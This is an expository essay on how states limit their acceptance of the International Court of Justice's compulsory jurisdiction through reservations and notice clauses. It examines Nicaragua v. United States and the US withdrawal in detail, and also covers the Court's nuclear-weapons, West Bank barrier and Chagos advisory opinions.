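Canada has several times written a reservation to protect a policy it expected others to challenge. In 1970 it excluded disputes about fishing and marine pollution near its coasts because it was about to pass laws that went beyond settled international rules. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told Parliament that Canada would not litigate vital issues where the law was "either inadequate or non-existent". In 1985 Canada removed the reservation but limited its acceptance to later disputes and events, which may have protected the same laws.

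On 10 May 1994 Canada excluded disputes about its conservation measures against vessels fishing in part of the north-west Atlantic. The same day, the government introduced a bill allowing officials to enforce such measures beyond Canada's 200-mile fishing zone. In March 1995 Canadian officers boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port, and Spain sued Canada.

Spain argued that Canada's reservation could cover only measures that were lawful under international law. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1998) the Court disagreed and dismissed the case. It held that judges should read a reservation "in a natural and reasonable way", with regard to what the state intended, and noted that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". Judge Pieter Kooijmans, who voted with the majority, thought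 this was legally correct but worried about its implications. The two sides had already settled the fishing dispute by negotiation, and the quarrel helped produce stronger international rules on shared fish stocks. Canada called the reservation temporary in 1994, but its current declaration still contains it.

The Court was equally strict with Pakistan in *Aerial Incident* (2000). In August 1999 India had shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, killing all sixteen people on board. India's declaration excluded disputes with any state that "is or has been a Member of the Commonwealth of Nations". Britain and its dominions had introduced this type of reservation in 1929, when they expected to create a Commonwealth tribunal, but they never did. Pakistan argued that the reservation was obsolete and that India kept it only to block Pakistani suits. The Court replied that, whatever India's reasons,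 it was "bound to apply" the limit.

These two judgments are good evidence that a government can rely on the limits it writes into its acceptance of jurisdiction. But neither depended on a military reservation, although India had one. Julian Chorus's *Yet to Be Deployed* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024) reports that the Court has apparently never refused a case explicitly because of such a reservation. Military reservations may discourage states from suing, or applicants may avoid them by relying on a treaty for jurisdiction instead.

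A vaguely worded reservation can also fail to protect a respondent. Kenya's declaration excluded disputes the parties had agreed to settle another way. When Somalia sued it over their sea boundary, Kenya pointed to an earlier memorandum between the two governments and to the procedures in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2017 the Court found that neither removed its jurisdiction. In Vermeer and Akande's reading, the Court will keep a case unless the other agreement clearly takes priority or the reservation is more specific.

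A reservation to a declaration does not necessarily block a suit under a treaty. France's 1966 declaration excluded "activities connected with the national defence", but in 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued over French nuclear tests in the Pacific under both that declaration and a 1928 treaty on settling disputes. The Court issued interim orders against France, which ended its declaration in January 1974. Penny notes that France did not simply add more reservations, partly because even a heavily restricted declaration would have left it open to new suits and requests for interim orders.

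### How six months' notice can defeat a suit

In 2017, after the Marshall Islands had sued it over nuclear disarmament, the United Kingdom added two exclusions to its declaration. One covers nuclear weapons. The other, a new type of reservation, excludes any claim unless the other state has described it in writing, and announced its intention to sue, at least six months before filing. Alan Duncan, the minister responsible, said the notice requirement would give diplomacy a chance. Latvia copied it in 2019, Canada in 2023, Poland in 2024 and Germany in 2025.

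Many treaties require states to negotiate before they go to court, so a notice requirement is not unusual by itself. But all of these states except Poland can also amend their declarations with immediate effect. A government with both rights can avoid almost any suit under the optional clause by amending its declaration after it receives notice and before the case is filed.

Suppose Ruritania has accepted jurisdiction on Canada's terms, and Arcadia wants to sue it over a law that allows the seizure of Arcadian property. On 1 March, Arcadia sends written notice of its claim. If Arcadia filed its case on 2 March, Ruritania could have the case dismissed because six months had not passed since the notice. Arcadia therefore waits, and the two governments negotiate through the spring and summer.

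By 30 August the talks have failed, and Ruritania's lawyers expect to lose in court. That day the foreign minister sends the UN Secretary-General a one-sentence reservation, effective immediately, that excludes disputes about the property law. Arcadia files its case on 1 September, the first day it may sue. The Court finds that Ruritania no longer accepts its jurisdiction over the dispute.

Without the notice clause, Arcadia could have filed on 1 March with no warning, and nothing Ruritania did later would have ended the case. Under Poland's terms, an amendment takes six months to take effect. A reservation sent on 30 August would not take effect until the end of February, so Arcadia's suit could go ahead. To block the suit, Ruritania would have to amend its declaration almost as soon as the notice arrived.

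Penny concludes that the Canadian, British and Latvian acceptances are compulsory in name only, and that the same concerns apply to Germany's. The legal scholar Geir Ulfstein reaches a similar conclusion about Britain's acceptance. Robert Kolb, another scholar, shares the concern but will not assume that Britain intends to use the clauses in this way.

The Court has not yet ruled on the combination of these clauses. It held in 2016 that a state may reserve the right to withdraw its declaration with immediate effect, so Penny thinks the judges are unlikely to stop a state from using the clauses to avoid the Court's jurisdiction. The clauses also differ from a self-judging reservation, because the Court can check for itself when the notice and the amendment arrived.

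Politics may do more than law to stop governments from changing their declarations after receiving notice of a suit, since a change would suggest that a government doubted its own case. Vermeer and Akande report that Australia knew that Nauru and Portugal were about to sue it, but chose not to change its declaration. Because of reciprocity, Canada would probably also have to give six months' notice of its own suits, and an opponent entitled to amend its declaration immediately could use that time to avoid the suit.

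The clause could also weaken the negotiations it is supposed to encourage. As Penny points out, a government that can remove the threat of a judgment has less reason to compromise.

### Canada's amendment after Iran sued it

Iran withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction in 1951, after the United Kingdom sued it over the nationalisation of a British oil company. It accepted jurisdiction again in June 2023, the day before it sued Canada, but only for disputes over the immunity of states and their property. Canadian law removes immunity from foreign states that Canada lists as supporters of terrorism, so victims can sue them in Canadian courts. Penny thinks it is not obvious that Canada would win. In 2012 the Court upheld Germany's immunity from Italian lawsuits over grave wartime crimes that Germany admitted.

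In August 2023, Canada replaced its 1994 declaration with one that kept the old reservations and added an anti-ambush clause and a notice clause, both modelled on Britain's. If these clauses had been in force earlier, Iran would have had to wait at least a year after making its own declaration, and give six months' notice, before suing. Canada could have excluded the dispute in the meantime. Even after waiting, Iran might have failed because its acceptance looked tailored to this one case.

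Canada published no explanation at the time. In February 2024 a senior official told a Senate committee that the notice clause encourages states to "sit down" and discuss a dispute before going to court, and could save the Court's resources. The official did not promise that Canada would leave its declaration unchanged during such discussions.

Iran's suit was probably only part of the reason for the change. An anti-ambush clause would have been enough to prevent another surprise from a newcomer, but the notice clause also applies to states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction decades ago. Penny mentions climate litigation as another foreseeable risk, because the UN General Assembly had asked the Court for an opinion on states' climate obligations that March, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced Canada. Penny recommends that Canada either give up the right to exclude a dispute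 after receiving notice of it or withdraw its declaration.

### Germany's amendment during Nicaragua's suit

The military reservation in Germany's 2008 declaration excludes disputes connected with "the deployment of armed forces abroad" or with the military use of German territory. The second exclusion protects Germany from suits over what the United States does from its air base at Ramstein.

Chorus reports on Völkerrechtsblog that experts who discussed the drafting of Germany's military reservation said Germany wanted to avoid litigation over humanitarian intervention while the law was unclear. They also noted that Germany already faced legal scrutiny within the UN, NATO and the EU when it used its forces, and that it hosted many American troops. Chorus doubts that Germany needs the reservation, since Italy also hosts foreign forces and takes part in missions abroad but has no such clause.

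Germany's military reservation appears to have helped it little when Nicaragua sued over its support for Israel. According to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026), Nicaragua sent Germany a note on 2 February 2024 demanding that it stop supplying arms, and sued on 1 March. Germany's anti-ambush clause did not apply because Nicaragua had accepted compulsory jurisdiction long before. Nicaragua told the Court that the military reservation had "no application" either, and German lawyers did not mention it at the first hearings. The reservation refers to deploying forces and using territory for military purposes, but does not mention arms exports.

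Germany deposited a new declaration on 29 October 2025 that took effect the next day. The text, printed in the Bundestag's *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025), does not affect pending cases. It keeps the 2008 military reservation word for word and adds the six-month notice clause. The military reservation permanently excludes certain subjects, and the Court decides whether a dispute falls within them. The notice clause covers every subject but only delays a suit, unless Germany amends its declaration in the meantime.

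The German government told parliament that recent experience had shown the need for substantive talks with other states before they sue. It did not name Nicaragua, and it called the declaration a strong and positive signal of Germany's support for international law. Marquardt calls that description "questionable at best" and argues that Germany is retreating from judicial scrutiny out of expediency. The government's explanation would be more convincing if amendments to Germany's declaration took effect only after a delay, as Poland's do, because this would allow time for talks without letting Germany escape the Court's jurisdiction.

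The new notice clause would have delayed only part of Nicaragua's case. Nicaragua would have had to wait until August 2024 to bring the claims that depended on the two declarations. But it also relied on the Genocide Convention, whose disputes clause requires neither notice nor negotiation, so it could still have filed its genocide claim on 1 March.

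## Nicaragua v. United States and the American withdrawal

Germany changed its declaration after Nicaragua sued it. Four decades earlier, the United States had tried to change its own three days before Nicaragua sued. Lawyers cite the resulting case, Nicaragua v. United States, more often than any other to explain why great powers avoid the Court.

Sandinista revolutionaries overthrew Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza, in July 1979. As the International Court of Justice (1986) recounted, the United States at first gave the new government economic aid but ended it in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Washington then supported the Contras, rebels who operated along Nicaragua's borders with Honduras and Costa Rica. In 1983 Congress openly voted money for them.

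In early 1984, people paid by an American government agency laid mines in or near the ports of El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. The president had authorised the operation, according to *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice's summary of its final judgment. The mines injured people and damaged property, and the United States never publicly warned shipping about them.

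On 4 April the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that Nicaragua had proposed. Two days later, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the UN Secretary-General to exclude from the American declaration any dispute with a Central American state or arising from events in Central America. The exclusion was to take effect immediately and last two years, to help the Contadora regional peace talks. The letter arrived on a Friday afternoon, and Nicaragua filed its case the following Monday.

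### The judgment of November 1984

The International Court of Justice heard the American objections separately from the merits and rejected them on 26 November 1984. It recorded four votes.

| Question | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction under the two states' declarations | 11–5 | Mosler (West Germany), Oda (Japan), Ago (Italy), Schwebel (United States), Jennings (United Kingdom) |
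| Jurisdiction under a 1956 friendship treaty | 14–2 | Ruda (Argentina), Schwebel |
| Jurisdiction on at least one of these grounds | 15–1 | Schwebel |
| Admissibility of the claims | 16–0 | None |

The first vote covered three American arguments, about Nicaragua's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, the Shultz letter and a reservation on multilateral treaties. The five dissenters did not agree with all of them.

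### Nicaragua's unfinished acceptance

The American declaration of 1946 applied only in relation to states that had accepted "the same obligation". Nicaragua had never made a declaration under the present Court's Statute and relied on one from September 1929, which accepted the Permanent Court's jurisdiction unconditionally. To be bound by it, Nicaragua also had to ratify the treaty establishing that court and send proof to the League of Nations in Geneva. In 1939 it telegraphed that it had ratified the treaty and would send the document, but the League never received the document. Nicaragua's representative suggested in 1984 that the document, if sent, might have been lost at sea during the war.

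The present Statute carries over old declarations that are "still in force". The United States argued that a declaration that had never bound Nicaragua could not still be in force. The Court replied that the declaration had been valid since 1929, although not binding, and had no expiry date. It lacked only ratification, and Nicaragua supplied the equivalent in 1945 by ratifying the UN Charter, which includes the new Statute. The judges relied partly on the French text, which refers to declarations made for a period that has not yet expired.

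The Court also found that Nicaragua had validly consented through its long silence. The Court's yearbooks had listed Nicaragua among the states bound by compulsory jurisdiction since the 1940s, and Nicaragua had never objected.

Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, found neither reason convincing. The French delegate who proposed the French wording in 1945 had said it changed nothing of substance. Jennings wrote of the missing ratification, "That which never began cannot be said to have had a duration at all." The Court's registrar compiled the yearbooks with a disclaimer, and careful readers could learn from a footnote that Nicaragua's ratification had apparently never arrived. American diplomatic records from 1943, 1955 and 1956 also suggested that Nicaraguan officials had doubted whether their country was bound.

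This is the weakest part of the judgment. Even Nagendra Singh, an Indian judge who voted with the majority, accepted that there was "room for differing views" and preferred to rely on the 1956 treaty. But Nicaragua could easily have repaired the defect. It could have deposited a new one-sentence declaration and sued at once, as Portugal did against India in 1955, because the American declaration had no anti-ambush clause. The United States would have had to depend on the Shultz letter.

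### The promise of six months' notice

The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before terminating its declaration. It argued that the Shultz letter only modified the declaration, so the promise did not apply. It also argued that Nicaragua could end its own declaration at any moment because that declaration had no time limit, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same freedom towards Nicaragua.

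The Court considered it irrelevant whether the letter modified or terminated the American declaration, since it was meant to end American consent to a whole group of disputes immediately. It held that the United States was bound by the notice period it had freely promised, and that reciprocity did not extend to such formalities. Nicaragua would in any case have had to give reasonable notice, and the three days from 6 to 9 April were too short to be reasonable.

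Hermann Mosler, the West German judge, voted against jurisdiction under the declarations because of the missing ratification, but agreed that the letter had no effect. At least twelve of the sixteen judges therefore rejected the American argument based on the letter.

Judges Jennings, Shigeru Oda and Stephen Schwebel accepted that the United States could change its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction with immediate effect, at least as far as Nicaragua was concerned. Jennings counted eleven occasions since 1954 when governments had changed their declarations immediately without having reserved a right to do so. Australia had done it to avoid a Japanese suit over pearl fisheries, and Britain to avoid one over the Buraimi Oasis in Arabia. No state had formally protested that such changes were unlawful. Jennings also thought it unfair to hold the few states with declarations to strict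 terms when most states had accepted no risk.

These precedents show that governments expected to be able to change their declarations freely. They support the American case less than they seem to, because Jennings did not say that any of the eleven governments had promised a waiting period and then ignored it.

Oda predicted that the judgment would lead states to end their declarations or remove their notice periods. Within a year, the United States gave notice that it was ending its declaration.

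### The Vandenberg reservation

The American declaration also excluded any dispute based on a multilateral treaty, unless every party to the treaty "affected by the decision" took part in the case or the United States gave special consent. Lawyers call this the Vandenberg reservation, after Senator Arthur Vandenberg. It came from a 1946 warning to the Senate by John Foster Dulles, later Secretary of State, that a judgment in a dispute among several countries might bind the United States but not others that had stayed outside the Court's jurisdiction.

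The senators drafted the reservation so badly that readers could not tell whether "affected" described the treaty or its parties. The legal scholar Herbert Briggs wrote in 1958 that "no one is quite sure what it means". India and the Philippines later adopted simpler versions that require every party to the treaty to be before the Court. Singh thought these versions would have worked as a bar from the start of a case.

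Nicaragua had invoked four multilateral treaties, including the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS). The United States argued that a ruling under them would affect El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, none of which was a party to the case. The Court postponed the question, saying it could not know which states its decision would affect until it had considered the merits. Schwebel called this an evasion, since Nicaragua's own pleadings made plain that its neighbours would be affected.

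The Court could wait because Nicaragua had other claims. In an opinion published with the final judgment (International Court of Justice, 1986), Judge Ni Zhengyu of China observed that, because of these claims, the judges did not have to choose hastily between dismissing the case and prejudging it. Some of the claims rested on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. The United States replied that these claims merely restated the treaty claims. The Court held that a customary rule continues to exist after states write it into a treaty, and even Schwebel doubted that the reservation excluded every claim.

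The United States could have invoked a more powerful reservation, the Connally amendment, to declare the dispute a domestic matter, but it told the Court that it had decided not to do so in this case.

### The 1956 friendship treaty

The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. Under the treaty, disputes about its interpretation or application went to the Court if diplomacy did not settle them. Nicaragua did not mention the treaty when it filed the case. It added the treaty in its first full written pleading, arguing that the mining of its harbours violated the freedom of commerce and navigation, but barely referred to it at the hearings.

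The United States objected that Nicaragua had never raised the treaty in negotiations and that its claims had no reasonable connection with a commercial agreement. The Court replied that it would make no sense to dismiss the claim when Nicaragua could immediately file it again. José María Ruda dissented because he thought negotiation was a condition of going to court, and Schwebel dissented because he thought the treaty had nothing to do with the use of force. Oda voted with the majority but worried that the Court might seem to be inviting a case "through the back door".

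The United States could not easily object to the treaty's jurisdiction clause, because it had successfully used an identical one against Iran in the Tehran hostages case. Jennings and Mosler also accepted jurisdiction under the treaty. Without the disputed 1929 declaration, therefore, the United States would still have faced claims over the mines, but Nicaragua's case would have been much smaller and would have depended on the treaty's exception for essential security interests.

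### Whether judges can deal with a continuing war

The remaining American objections came closest to the old argument that security disputes do not belong in court. The United States said that the UN Charter assigned questions about the use of force to the Security Council, and that judging a claim of self-defence during the fighting could weaken the right of self-defence. It argued that a court needed settled facts, which a changing war did not provide, and could not give the two sides the continuous practical guidance needed to control a conflict. It also argued that the proceedings would disrupt the Contadora talks and that Nicaragua's neighbours had to be parties to the case.

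All sixteen judges found the claims admissible. The Court said that the Charter gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace, and that judges can examine self-defence because it is a legal right. Nicaragua would lose if it could not prove the facts, but the difficulty of proving them was no reason to dismiss the case in advance. The judges also recalled that the United States had itself tried to bring seven cases in the 1950s over attacks on its military aircraft.

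The Court answered that the neighbours could apply to intervene or bring cases of their own. This offered them less than it seemed to, because the Court had already refused, without a hearing, El Salvador's request to intervene on jurisdiction.

Schwebel, the American judge, left himself free to revisit his vote on admissibility at the merits stage, but he did not find his government's arguments convincing at this point. His vote is strong evidence against the claim that a continuing war is inherently unfit for judgment, although it does not show that a judgment would help to end such a war.

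### The walkout

On 18 January 1985 the United States told the Court that the judgment was "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law" and that it would take no further part in the case. The State Department said publicly that the conflict was a political problem unsuited to a court. It also refused to show secret intelligence to a bench that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

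The Court replied in its final judgment that a state which appears in court to contest jurisdiction accepts that it may lose, and cannot sensibly argue "that the Court had jurisdiction only to declare that it lacked jurisdiction". The case continued without the United States, but the judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded in fact and law.

On 7 October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its declaration altogether, this time observing the six-month notice period. Ende reports that the State Department cited the weak protection US reservations had given, complaints about the Court's composition, and the United States' inability to use its own acceptance against other states. The termination did not affect Nicaragua's case, which was already before the Court.

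### The judgment of June 1986

The Court gave its final judgment on 27 June 1986. These were the main votes.

| Finding | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| The Vandenberg reservation applies | 11–4 | Ruda, Elias, Sette-Camara, Ni |
| Collective self-defence does not justify the American actions | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Arming, training and financing the Contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
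| Attacks on ports, patrol boats and a naval base were an unlawful use of force | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Laying the mines broke customary law | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Laying the mines broke the 1956 treaty | 14–1 | Schwebel |
| Failing to give warning of the mines broke customary law | 14–1 | Oda |

The reservation applied because of the American defence. The United States said it was using force to protect El Salvador, under the right of collective self-defence. A ruling on whether the UN and OAS charters permitted this would affect El Salvador's right to receive help, and El Salvador was not a party to the case. The Court therefore could not decide any claim based on the two charters.

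The Court then decided nearly the same questions under customary law, which also forbids states to use force against each other or to intervene in each other's affairs, for example by coercing a government over its political system. It held that training and arming the Contras could amount to a use of force, while merely giving them money was intervention but not force.

A state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. The Court held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an armed attack, so Nicaraguan help for the guerrillas in El Salvador could not have justified the American response. A state may also use force in another's defence only if the victim has declared that it was attacked and asked for help.

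The Court rejected some of Nicaragua's claims. It was not satisfied that the United States had created the Contras or planned all their operations, and it found too little evidence of American control to hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, including alleged atrocities.

The reservation kept two treaties out of the case but did little to protect the United States. It excluded disputes based on the source of the law, and the same conduct also broke rules from another source. A reservation covering hostilities, like those of some other states, would have blocked claims under the declarations much more effectively, but it would not have stopped the claim under the 1956 treaty.

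### Did the Court go too far, or was the United States losing?

Pax argues that the 1984 judgment broke with decades of judicial restraint, during which judges had insisted on a state's actual consent and interpreted their own powers narrowly. The Court's handling of Nicaragua's 1929 declaration supports this criticism, but the consent in doubt was Nicaragua's. The United States had clearly accepted suits from any state with a valid declaration, and its attempt to withdraw that consent failed because it had promised to wait before a withdrawal took effect.

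The complaint about hostile judges is harder to sustain. The two Warsaw Pact judges in 1984 came from the Soviet Union and Poland, and without them the vote on the declarations would still have been 9–5. No Soviet judge took part in the 1986 judgment, and the twelve judges who ruled against the United States on the use of force included nationals of France, Italy and Norway, all NATO members. The Italian judge, Roberto Ago, had voted against jurisdiction under the declarations in 1984. But all five dissenters in the 1984 vote on the declarations came from the United States or its close allies, so political background may have influenced judges on both sides.

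The timing suggests that losing was a major reason for the American withdrawal. The United States argued its case fully in 1984 and rejected the Court's authority only after the Court ruled against it. The judges had unanimously rejected its claim that the Court could not handle such disputes, and it faced a hearing on the mines it had laid in Nicaragua's ports. Schwebel, the judge most sympathetic to its case, later agreed that failing to announce the mines was unlawful.

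When the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, it had lost only on jurisdiction and admissibility. It might have won more on the merits if it had stayed and presented evidence about Nicaragua's role in El Salvador, but it said that doing so would expose its intelligence. It may have left both because it expected to lose and because it wanted to protect that intelligence, and the record does not show which reason mattered more.

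Neither reason required the United States to leave compulsory jurisdiction permanently. Ende argues that termination was unwarranted because a new declaration with better reservations could have met the government's objections. The argument is persuasive about the gaps in the old reservations and about surprise suits, which other states have excluded. It is less persuasive if officials believed the judges would interpret any reservation against the United States, although the Court's later decisions in favour of Canada and India suggest that this fear was exaggerated.

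### Later American treaties

After 1985 the United States became much more careful about clauses that let other states sue it. It joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 on condition that it must specifically consent to each case before the Court. In 1994 it made a similar reservation to the convention against racial discrimination and opted out of the Court clause in the convention against torture. In 2015 it opted out of the Court clauses in the two nuclear conventions, although it had accepted the disputes clause in the original nuclear material convention in 1982.

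The Nicaragua case was probably not the only cause. The United States had stopped signing friendship treaties like its 1956 treaty with Nicaragua by the end of the 1960s, and governments were already giving the Court a smaller role in new treaties. But after 1985 the United States repeatedly chose to opt out of jurisdiction clauses that other parties had accepted.

In May 1985 the United States gave notice that it would end its friendship treaty with Nicaragua, but it left similar treaties with other countries in force, including its 1955 treaty with Iran. Iran relied on that treaty in 1992 to sue the United States over attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

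## Nuclear weapons before the Court: advisory opinions and the Marshall Islands lawsuits

Opponents of nuclear weapons have tried two ways to get the Court to rule on them. In the 1990s they persuaded UN bodies to ask for advisory opinions, which need no consent from the states concerned. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states on the same day.

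### How advisory opinions work

Only UN bodies, not states, can request an advisory opinion. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), need the Assembly's authorisation, and the agencies may ask only about matters within the scope of their activities.

Security questions usually reach the Court through the General Assembly, because no state has a veto there. The Security Council has requested only one opinion, in 1970, on South Africa's presence in Namibia. All states may send the Court their views, and the judges normally hold public hearings.

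The Court can give an advisory opinion without any state's consent, because the opinion is addressed to the body that asked for it and binds nobody. States can agree in a treaty to accept an opinion as decisive, as they did in the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, but this is rare.

A government may see little difference between an advisory opinion on its conduct and a judgment. The Court can decline to answer, since its Statute provides only that it "may" give an opinion. However, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), it said that only "compelling reasons" could justify a refusal and that it had never found any. It still had not found any by the end of 2025. The Permanent Court declined once, in the Eastern Carelia case.

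A state's objection could in principle be a compelling reason for the Court to refuse to give an advisory opinion, if the opinion would bypass the need for that state's consent. The Court has always found that the question also concerned the United Nations as a whole, so it has not yet refused an opinion on this ground.

### The World Health Organization's request

The requests about nuclear weapons grew out of a campaign called the World Court Project. Associations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists led it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). In May 1993 WHO's governing assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations, in view of the effects on health and the environment. WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the organisation had no authority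 to ask.

On 8 July 1996 the Court declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer WHO's question. According to the United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the Court found that WHO was authorised to request opinions and had asked a legal question, but that the question fell outside its work. WHO could prepare for a nuclear attack and treat the victims, but its tasks would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful. The use of force, the regulation of arms and disarmament were matters for the United Nations, not its specialised agencies.

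Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, dissented. He argued that prevention is part of any health authority's work, and that a country struck by nuclear weapons would have to turn to WHO because its own health services would have collapsed.

The decision limits which bodies can bring arms questions to the Court. It would probably not stop an organisation that states created to deal with a particular weapon, such as the OPCW, from asking about that weapon.

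### The General Assembly's request

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the broader question of whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The resolution passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions.

The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and others urged the Court not to reply. They argued that the question was vague and abstract, that an answer would not help the Assembly, and that it might disrupt disarmament negotiations. Some said the judges would have to make law instead of applying it. The Court replied that an advisory question need not arise from an actual dispute and that the Assembly could decide for itself what was useful. It had heard opposite predictions about the effect on negotiations and saw no way to choose between them. It also said that it would state the existing law and would not legislate.

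Only Shigeru Oda, the Japanese judge, voted against answering the request. He thought its supporters wanted to promote the abolition of nuclear weapons more than to find out what the law was, and that abolition was a matter for political negotiation.

The states that objected still took part, and Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all told the Court that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear powers that appeared denied that international law restricted what they could do. Although these governments had the most reason to repeat Acheson's claim that law does not deal with questions of ultimate power, none did so in 1995.

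The fourteen judges voted as follows.

| Finding | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| The Court should give an opinion | 13–1 | Oda |
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 | None |
| No rule prohibits them comprehensively and universally | 11–3 | Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma |
| Any threat or use must comply with the Charter's rules on force | 14–0 | None |
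| It should also be compatible with the law of armed conflict | 14–0 | None |
| It would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence | 7–7, decided by the president | Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma, Higgins |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations | 14–0 | None |

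### The split over a state's survival

The law of armed conflict forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and those that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules. But the United Kingdom had argued that a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in an empty region, might kill few civilians. The judges said they could not rule on this argument because none of the states defending such a use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or shown that it would not escalate.

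At the start of the opinion, the Court said it would not need to write "scenarios" or assess complex strategic information. By the end, it cited a lack of facts as one reason for not answering the question fully. The states that called the question too abstract were therefore partly right, although the Court answered most of it.

Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's Algerian president, used his casting vote to pass the finding that the judges could not say whether nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against it had conflicting reasons, which the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* summarises. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought that the threat or use of nuclear weapons could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances. He noted that a perceived nuclear threat may have deterred Iraq from using chemical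 and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Gilbert Guillaume of France believed that international law could not deny a state its last means of survival.

Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone considered every use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought the law and facts were sufficient for a definite answer. Rosalyn Higgins of the United Kingdom called the Court's failure to reach one unnecessary and legally wrong. Oda saw that failure as confirmation that the Court should have declined the request.

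The outcome gives some support to the view that judges cannot rule on a state's survival, since the Court stopped when it reached that question. But the judges disagreed more about what the law required than about whether they could rule on survival. Six of the seven who voted against the finding believed that the law did provide an answer, and Carl-August Fleischhauer, a German judge who voted for it, also thought the Court should have gone further and accepted nuclear weapons as a possible last resort within very narrow limits.

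### The duty to negotiate disarmament

The Assembly had not asked about disarmament, but the judges added a unanimous finding on it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The Court held that the parties must achieve complete nuclear disarmament through good-faith negotiations, not just attend talks.

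This demanding interpretation left open whether the duty bound states outside the treaty. The Court said that the duty formally concerned the treaty's 182 parties at the time, which did not include India, Pakistan or Israel. Bedjaoui argued in a separate declaration that the duty had become customary law and applied to every state, but the Court as a whole did not say so clearly.

That December the General Assembly called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention to begin in 1997. By 2016 it had passed a similar resolution every year, but the nuclear powers had not started negotiating. Article VI already bound them, so the opinion gave their critics a stronger legal argument without changing what the nuclear powers did.

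### Later opinions on security matters

The Court has since answered several questions about military occupation and disputed territory. The General Assembly asked the four below, and the state concerned objected each time.

The first was about the barrier that Israel began building in 2002 after a series of suicide bombings by Palestinians from the West Bank. Israel argued that the Court should not rule on part of its conflict with the Palestinians without its consent. The Court's overview of the case, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall*, explains that the question went beyond a bilateral dispute and directly concerned the United Nations. In July 2004 the Court found, by 14 votes to 1, that building the barrier inside occupied territory was unlawful. It was not convinced that the route was necessary for Israel's security. It said Israel had to stop the work, dismantle those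 sections and pay compensation.

NDTV's *Israel must tear down West Bank barrier* (2009) reported that Israel did not recognise the ruling. Israel had built about 190 kilometres of the barrier by early 2004. *West Bank Barrier*, from the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), puts the completed length at 465 kilometres out of a planned 712, with 85 percent of the structure inside the West Bank. Israel did move some sections after its own Supreme Court ordered changes, but the ICJ deserves little of the credit. The Supreme Court ordered the first changes shortly before the advisory opinion, and in 2005 it expressly declined to adopt the opinion's conclusion.

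The second opinion had more effect. In 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, the United Kingdom separated the Chagos Archipelago from the colony. It later removed the inhabitants to make way for an American military base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue because the British declaration excludes disputes with members of the Commonwealth, so in 2017 it persuaded the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. The Court held in February 2019, by 13 votes to 1, that the United Kingdom had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

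The British government called the opinion non-binding and ignored a six-month deadline that the Assembly then set. But in 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the opinion to treat Mauritius as sovereign over the islands in a boundary case against the Maldives. Britain opened talks with Mauritius the next year. In May 2025 it signed a treaty, subject to ratification, to give up sovereignty while keeping Diego Garcia on a 99-year lease. British ministers defended the deal partly by arguing that further legal rulings could threaten the base. The opinion had become hard for Britain to ignore, but this took six years and the treaty preserved what mattered most to Britain's security.

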